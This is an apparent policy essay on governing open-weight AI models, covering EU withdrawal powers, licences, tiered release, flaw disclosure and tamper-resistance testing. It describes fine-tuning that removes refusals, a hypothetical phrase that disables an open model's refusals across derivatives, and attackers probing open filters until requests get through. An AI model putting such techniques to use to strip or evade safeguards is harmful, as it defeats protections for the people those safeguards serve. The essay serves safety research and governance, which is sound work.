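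There is good reason to spare small modifiers the full duties. Many of them change nothing a regulator would care about, and the duties would deter some of them and produce paperwork that nobody reads.

The Commission makes those who make large changes to a model responsible because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such changes would affect the risk. Small changes are much easier to foresee, so this reasoning implies that the developer of a systemic-risk model should consider cheap fine-tuning and the removal of refusals in its own assessment. That would make tampering tests hard to leave out. The Commission has not stated this conclusion.

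A foreign developer can in some cases avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on duties for a model whose training records it does not have.

The most direct attempt to divide the work among everyone involved is a set of voluntary guidelines from 2024. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, worked on them with GitHub. The guidelines sort the tasks of model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers into preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. They do not give a developer the right to demand a repair from the next party in the chain.

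### Withdrawal and recall

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that deliberately or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

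The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing further supply, and recalling it as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A developer of open weights can withdraw a model by deleting its download page, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

A request to the provider might not affect copies on the same hub either. If the Commission could have made such a request to Runway about Stable Diffusion 1.5, the community copy could have stayed up. The person who uploaded it had not developed the model, so they would probably not have counted as its provider.

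The power could still achieve more than the voluntary withdrawals did. The Commission could ask for mitigation as well as removal, for example by having a developer publish a warning, notify known customers and list the affected versions. Companies that had built products on the model would then have a documented reason to replace it.

Unlike an open-weight model, a hosted model can be shut off by the company that runs it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which stopped all legitimate use (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Khawam argues that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

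MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail a safety review and enforcing the ban through hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Opponents say this would stop only law-abiding companies, since criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that the same is true of many laws, and that driving a model underground makes it harder to find and less attractive to use.

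Both are partly right, because they have different users in mind. A ban, like a voluntary withdrawal, would do more to prevent accidents and casual misuse than to stop determined misusers, and it would be least effective for models that fit on a laptop. MacCarthy also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, because the main hubs and hosts operate in several countries.

As of mid-October, the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put the companies that make them on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences by American companies and support for domestic open models. A procurement ban stops government offices from using a model, regardless of its safety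 record, but doesn't affect copies held by anyone else.

The EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, took effect on 2 December 2026. Authorities can use it against "nudification" apps, including those built on open models, without having to withdraw the underlying model.

### Why licences cannot detect misuse

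A licence can forbid fraud, surveillance or weapons research, but it doesn't block these uses or alert the developer to them. To enforce the licence, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible, show which model they used, and win a case in a court with jurisdiction over them.

Each of these steps often fails for downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. Meta could not recover the weights. The applications in the earlier audit of licences also seldom kept a model's use restrictions.

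A licence may not bind everyone who uses an open model. Most open-source licences rely on copyright, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation doubts that copyright covers model weights, because they are "basically data". If he is right, someone who obtained a copy without agreeing to any terms might have no legal obligation to the developer.

Use restrictions still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They also give a hub or hosting company clear grounds for removing a customer. But they create legal uncertainty for honest users. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences often contain elaborate restrictions that are hard to interpret, even if well intended.

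Licence terms are becoming simpler. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of its OpenMDW licence, which it developed with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. This single licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law to everything a developer publishes with a model. Users have almost no obligations apart from attribution, but they lose their rights if they sue over patents or copyright in the model's materials. Nvidia has replaced its own licence terms with OpenMDW.

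OpenMDW defines what people may do with a model far better than a mix of custom licences does, but it does not require them to install corrections or pass on warnings. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer it to an established licence such as Apache 2.0, which does not require these things either.

### Signatures and component lists

Technical standards can help with the narrower problem of identifying exactly which model someone has. To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the files against the list, and the check will fail if even one number has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation published the first full version of its model-signing tool in 2025.

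A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into a product. Two formats that software companies use, SPDX and CycloneDX, have sections for AI models and their datasets. If anyone who modified a model included the parent model's hash in such a list, a hub could find every derivative of a faulty version that has a list. The parent tags on Hugging Face do not allow this.

Neither signatures nor lists show that a model is safe, since anyone who develops or modifies a model can sign it even if it has a serious fault or lacks safeguards. A derivative has new files, so its maker has to sign it again and can leave out the parent model. Signatures and lists are useful mainly to honest companies that want to receive warnings, and hubs could encourage their use by filling in the parent's hash automatically.

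### The proposal for tiered release

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard or framework for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights, and this remains true. Since then, the G7 has agreed on names, the Linux Foundation has standardised permissions, and the EU has begun to enforce its rules on systemic risk. But OpenAI judges an open release against a fixed level of danger, while DeepSeek judges it against other companies' models, and there is no shared rule for choosing between these approaches.

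Özcan and colleagues illustrate the problem mainly by comparing two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially helpful for making weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1 was freely available and scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that such benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the comparison shows only that the public could not tell whether R1 was more dangerous.

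One proposal would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded agreed risk thresholds but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank check who receives their data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that withholds the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

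Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues would eventually like formal international standards, but think setting them is too slow to keep up with AI development.

Tiers have an advantage over a single yes-or-no decision because a developer can move a model from the sandbox to open download as evidence accumulates, though it can't safely move the model back. The tier for verified researchers is the most fragile, since one careless or dishonest recipient could publish the weights. A sandbox avoids that risk, but it would have to let researchers modify the model so they could test its resistance to tampering.

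The proposal also depends on measurements that are still unreliable. Özcan and colleagues list TAR among the promising safeguards, although outside testers had already recovered most of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. If a model's tier had been based on TAR's original results, the model would have been released as safer than it was. Institutes would have to revise their tests often, but they could not reverse releases approved under the old tests, because the weights would already be public.

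### The case against early standards

In a July 2026 open letter, Nvidia and the other signatories warned that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). A strict rule in one country does not stop developers in another from publishing models that people can download just as easily.

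Another concern is that uniform testing rules would cost small developers proportionally more. Suppose the required tests cost $2 million. That adds 0.2% for a company that spends $1 billion on a model but 20% for a laboratory that spends $10 million, and the laboratory may decide not to publish. The rules would then leave publishing to the largest companies, several of which sell closed models.

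The wording of a standard can also favour closed models. If regulators require every developer to monitor use, log requests and correct faults within a week, only companies that host their models can comply, however responsible a publisher of weights is. A standard written too soon may also commit developers to a poor method. If regulators had adopted the tests that early defences passed in 2024, developers would have spent money on safeguards that failed within a few months.

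The usual answer is that duties can grow with a model's capabilities, as they already do to some extent under existing laws. The EU requires little of an ordinary open-source model and much more of one trained with over 10^25 operations. Its code of practice lets smaller companies write less detailed reports. Under California's SB 53, a developer below the revenue limit must publish basic information about its model and report incidents, but does not need a full risk framework.

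However, computing power is a crude basis for scaling these requirements. A small model trained to imitate a stronger one, or specialised in hacking, can be more dangerous than a large general model. The Commission can address this by designating models below its threshold, provided that somebody tests them and identifies the danger. Özcan and colleagues also treat size as a rough proxy and want evaluations against specific threats to decide a model's tier.

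Scaling duties to a developer's size addresses the objection about cost better than the one about closed firms, because a large open developer would still face duties it cannot perform. Regulators could base those duties on what each party controls. A hosting company can watch its traffic and replace a faulty version. A developer can test modified copies before release, keep a contact address open and put a warning on its model page. Even a small laboratory can afford the contact address and the warning. Developers could still publish weights if they had to tell known users about a fault, but a duty to log every use would amount to a ban on publishing them.

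## How missing standards affect shared safety work

A developer that keeps a contact address open will receive reports about its model, but a flaw in an open model usually affects other people's models too. To fix it, people who may never have dealt with each other have to cooperate without an agreed process.

### One flaw report and 400 derivatives

Suppose a researcher finds a harmless-looking phrase that makes an open base model stop refusing harmful requests. The model has 400 public derivatives, and ten companies host it. The developer can train the next version to ignore the phrase, and the hosting companies can start filtering the phrase today. Whoever made each derivative has to check whether it reacts to the phrase.

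The researcher will probably start with the developer, which may have no way to receive the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that dealt with particular AI flaws usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%), which means copying a model through its answers, but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%).

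Even if the developer accepts the report, it may not pass it on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when several models could plausibly have the same flaw. The forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only their own systems, so the researcher has to contact everyone else separately. At half an hour per report, telling the developer, the ten hosts and the 400 modifiers would take more than 200 hours.

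The forms also collect different information. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most identify the model only by name, although developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version and how the reporter accessed it. Anyone who has modified the model would also need the version to work out whether their derivative came from the faulty one.

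Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A reporter fills in one form with six required fields and chooses who should receive it. If the report is tagged with a particular model, the software adds the relevant developers and coordinating bodies to the recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which Meta, for instance, would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Anyone who modifies a model could subscribe to the parent model's tag in the same way.

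FLARE-AI does not yet handle flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Numbered records and coordinated disclosure

Software companies share a system for identifying flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw gets a number, so a browser maker and a hospital's IT department know they are discussing the same one. The system recorded 48,171 flaws in 2025, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

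The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a patch, and they publish the details once the patch is ready. The table compares this with what would happen to the hypothetical phrase.

| Stage | Software flaw | Phrase that disables an open model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the flaw | A CVE number | Usually no number |
| Keeping it secret | Until a patch is ready | Hard, because hundreds of modifiers need to know |
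| Finding affected products | Component lists and product names, often incomplete | Parent tags, often missing |
| Repairing it | Users install the patch | Hosts add a filter; users switch to new weights; modifiers redo their work |

Flaws in a model's behaviour mostly fall outside the CVE system. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in the software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks or hallucinations, which it asks people to report through other channels. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this division, arguing that a CVE number should help people fix a specific weakness, whereas most attacks on models work on models in general. A record stating that one model can be jailbroken would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the affected weights can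 be identified and tracked.

That argument is sound for general weaknesses but weaker for the hypothetical phrase, which works on one version and its descendants. Giving the phrase a number would let people who modify a model look up whether its parent was affected. The number could come from a separate register, so the meaning of a CVE number would not change.

Keeping a flaw secret is a harder problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, reports that participants questioned whether coordinated disclosure can work for AI flaws that nobody can patch. In the hypothetical case, sending the phrase to 400 strangers would be much like publishing it, and people could misuse it on old copies indefinitely. The researcher could tell the developer and the ten hosts first so they could filter the phrase. The model hub could then test the derivatives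 itself and send each modifier only the result. This would protect most hosted users before the phrase became widely known.

Software companies struggle to trace flaws downstream even with a mature system for naming them. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, speakers said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products that contain it. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number. Maintainers complained of duplicate and false reports written with AI. Making model flaws easier to report could bring small developers many such reports.

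The closest test of whether warnings reach people downstream is a study of unsafe model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Public software projects still referred to 3,757 of them, or 22%. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One text classifier with over 655,000 downloads was in 449 code repositories.

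These models had a common scanner and a public record for each affected model, which the hypothetical flaw lacks. Yet many remained in use. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how the code used flagged models, and found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. But some of the code may be older than the warnings or no longer in use. The study also did not compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so the warnings may still have put off many other developers.

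### Legal protection for testers

Like open-weight developers, other AI developers fail to protect good-faith testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

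Software security researchers already had some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour framework for AI testing in January. CyberScoop notes that the framework covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, but companies decide whether to adopt it.

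Someone who tests downloaded weights on their own computer has no account to lose, though the licence may still restrict them. The researcher in the example would also need to check whether the copies at ten hosting companies react to the phrase, and each company has its own terms. If all ten had adopted the same safe harbour, the researcher wouldn't have to read ten sets of terms.

No company can waive criminal law, and if an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they examined included instructions for that situation. FLARE-AI has reporters state at the start whether such material is involved and, if so, directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

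### Why test results are hard to compare

Teams that test open models can differ in the attack they choose, how they run it and what they count as harm. Suppose one team reports that its defence survives 500 training steps with batches of 64 examples, and another that its defence survives 2,000 steps with batches of 8. The second defence survived four times as many steps but half as many examples (16,000 compared with 32,000). The teams may also have trained at different speeds or on different data, so neither count shows which defence is better. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing power or effort, and have not agreed on which to use.

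Hossain and colleagues show how much a defence's test results depend on the attack used. They tested Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut the model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. Two teams using different attacks could therefore truthfully report opposite results, one that Booster nearly solved the problem and the other that it barely helped.

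The choice of harm test also affects the results. Hossain and colleagues compared their main test with three others and found that scores after tampering were only moderately correlated, at 0.54 to 0.71. Even a test of general ability can be misleading. The defence TAR lowered a Llama model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, but eight points of that loss came from the model not giving answers in the requested format.

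### Shared toolkits and the reporting checklist

The obvious remedy is for everyone to run the same tests. Hossain and colleagues published a toolkit called SafeTuneBed in 2025 and developed it into TamperBench, which runs a set of attacks on any compatible model and scores the results the same way. It also includes seven defences that researchers can apply to their own models. So far, the tests cover refusal training but not filtered training data. In a preliminary test, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 for harmfulness after tampering, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

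Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, take a different approach. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of harmful requests it answers by its score on a test of related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference in this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards:

gap = (compliance after × knowledge after) − (compliance before × knowledge before)

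For example, a model might answer 5% of harmful requests and score 70% on knowledge, which gives 3.5% when multiplied together. After tampering, it might answer 95% and score 68%, which gives 64.6%, a gap of about 61 percentage points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap grew with model size in both families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which means refusals had been blocking access to more dangerous ability in the larger models.

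The gap measures how much the safeguards were hiding, so a dangerous model can have a small gap. A capable model that never refused anything would have a gap of about zero, yet TamperBench could give it one of the worst scores. Two teams using different shared toolkits could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders. They would need to agree on what to measure and publish the underlying scores alongside the final figure.

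Casper and colleagues found that the toolkits available in 2025 did not fully deal with differences in training settings or the variety of possible attacks. TamperBench has since reduced the first problem by testing each attack with 40 settings. But developers can train against any fixed set of tests, and Casper and colleagues warn that superficial safeguards could pass. Testers could keep some attacks private and replace them regularly, but this would make the results harder for outsiders to repeat.

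The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open release. A common checklist would make missing information easier to notice, but the checklist alone would not make the answers comparable, because "we tested the model after tampering" could describe an attack that took ten minutes or one that cost a million dollars.

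### Filters that can be updated separately

Published filter models include Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. In October 2025, OpenAI, working with ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools, released gpt-oss-safeguard. The model checks text against a written policy supplied by the operator, who can change the rules by editing the policy, without any training.

Such a filter is well suited to the hypothetical phrase. Its publisher could update it in days without changing the main model. The update would also cover derivatives, because the filter examines text regardless of which model wrote it. If all ten hosts installed the update, customers using any of the 400 derivatives through those hosts would be protected before any modifier retrained a model.

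Someone who runs their own copy of a model to misuse it can leave the filter out, but companies building products have a reason to keep it on. Someone attacking a hosted service can also download an open filter and test requests against it until one gets through. Updating the filter regularly makes this testing less useful, and the host can add a private filter as a second layer.

Hosts could more easily update their filters together if they shared test cases. A researcher who found a phrase that gets past a filter could then submit it once, with several variations, and every host could check whether its own filter caught them without blocking harmless requests. If the filters sort harms into different categories, someone first has to translate the report into each filter's categories. Longpre and colleagues found the same problem with reporting forms, whose categories do not map easily onto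 each other.

### Other reasons cooperation fails

Standards would not solve all of these problems, because some companies have little reason to cooperate. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI companies lack a reporting channel because they are young and put growth ahead of security. Software companies worked out how to receive security reports long ago, so a lack of known methods cannot explain why a third of AI companies have no channel. According to the 2023 workshop report, a company may also prefer not to learn about flaws, particularly when AI flaws attract so much attention.

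Companies also have weak commercial reasons to work on safeguards for open models. Casper and colleagues describe research on these safeguards as risky for researchers and limited in reward, because every safeguard will fail against enough tampering. Much of the benefit also goes to people who never pay the developer. A standard could specify how to share a flaw report, but a company that fears helping its rivals may still keep the report to itself.

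Rivalry between the United States and China could make sharing harder still. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mainly in North America and Europe, and their list of AI developers includes no Chinese company. That is a serious gap in a reporting network, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Political distrust may explain the gap, but so may language or the researchers' existing contacts. Rivalry has not prevented testing, since anyone can download the weights. Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen models alongside Llama ones, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. Rivalry may matter more when a tester in one country has to persuade a developer in the other to fix a problem.

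The number of trials would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the method. Hossain and colleagues needed 360 trials for each of their 21 models, or 7,560 in total. Testing the roughly 3,300 models that appear on Hugging Face each day the same way would take about 1.2 million trials a day. Testing only 250 popular models would take 90,000 in total. A common method would at least let laboratories divide those models between them and trust each other's results.

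These studies do not compare companies that share a standard with similar companies that do not, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. The evidence is strongest for test results, where different methods demonstrably produce different answers. It is weaker for flaw reporting. Incompatible forms clearly waste researchers' time, but flagged models remain in use, which suggests that better forms alone would leave many people using faulty models.

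### Joint research without formal standards

Open models have also made much joint research possible without formal standards. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Across eight families of open models, they found 258 papers that needed access to the weights, or 242 without duplicates. They also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models.

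Researchers used the models in eight broad ways. Five, including combining and compressing models, were possible only with the weights. Two others, fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings, usually needed the weights because companies offer only limited access to closed models. The eighth was prompting, which works on both open and closed models, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals are central to safety research. Without the weights, Qi and colleagues could not have shown that RepNoise and TAR were less durable than their developers' tests had suggested.

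About 35% of the papers had authors from both universities and companies, so researchers were already working together across employers. But Miller and colleagues studied research in general and deliberately selected papers that needed model weights. Their study shows what access to them allows researchers to do, but it did not measure how much safer any model became.

Safety researchers also cooperate informally when they use the same public test questions or download each other's models, as Hossain and colleagues did with the defended versions of Llama. Bengio and colleagues report that developers of closed models also frequently adopt safety techniques from open ones, and that improvements to closed models often inform open research.

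This is good evidence against waiting for formal standards before doing research. Repair is harder without them, because a useful paper can spread among interested people, whereas a warning about the phrase has to reach all 400 modifiers, including those who have lost interest in their models.
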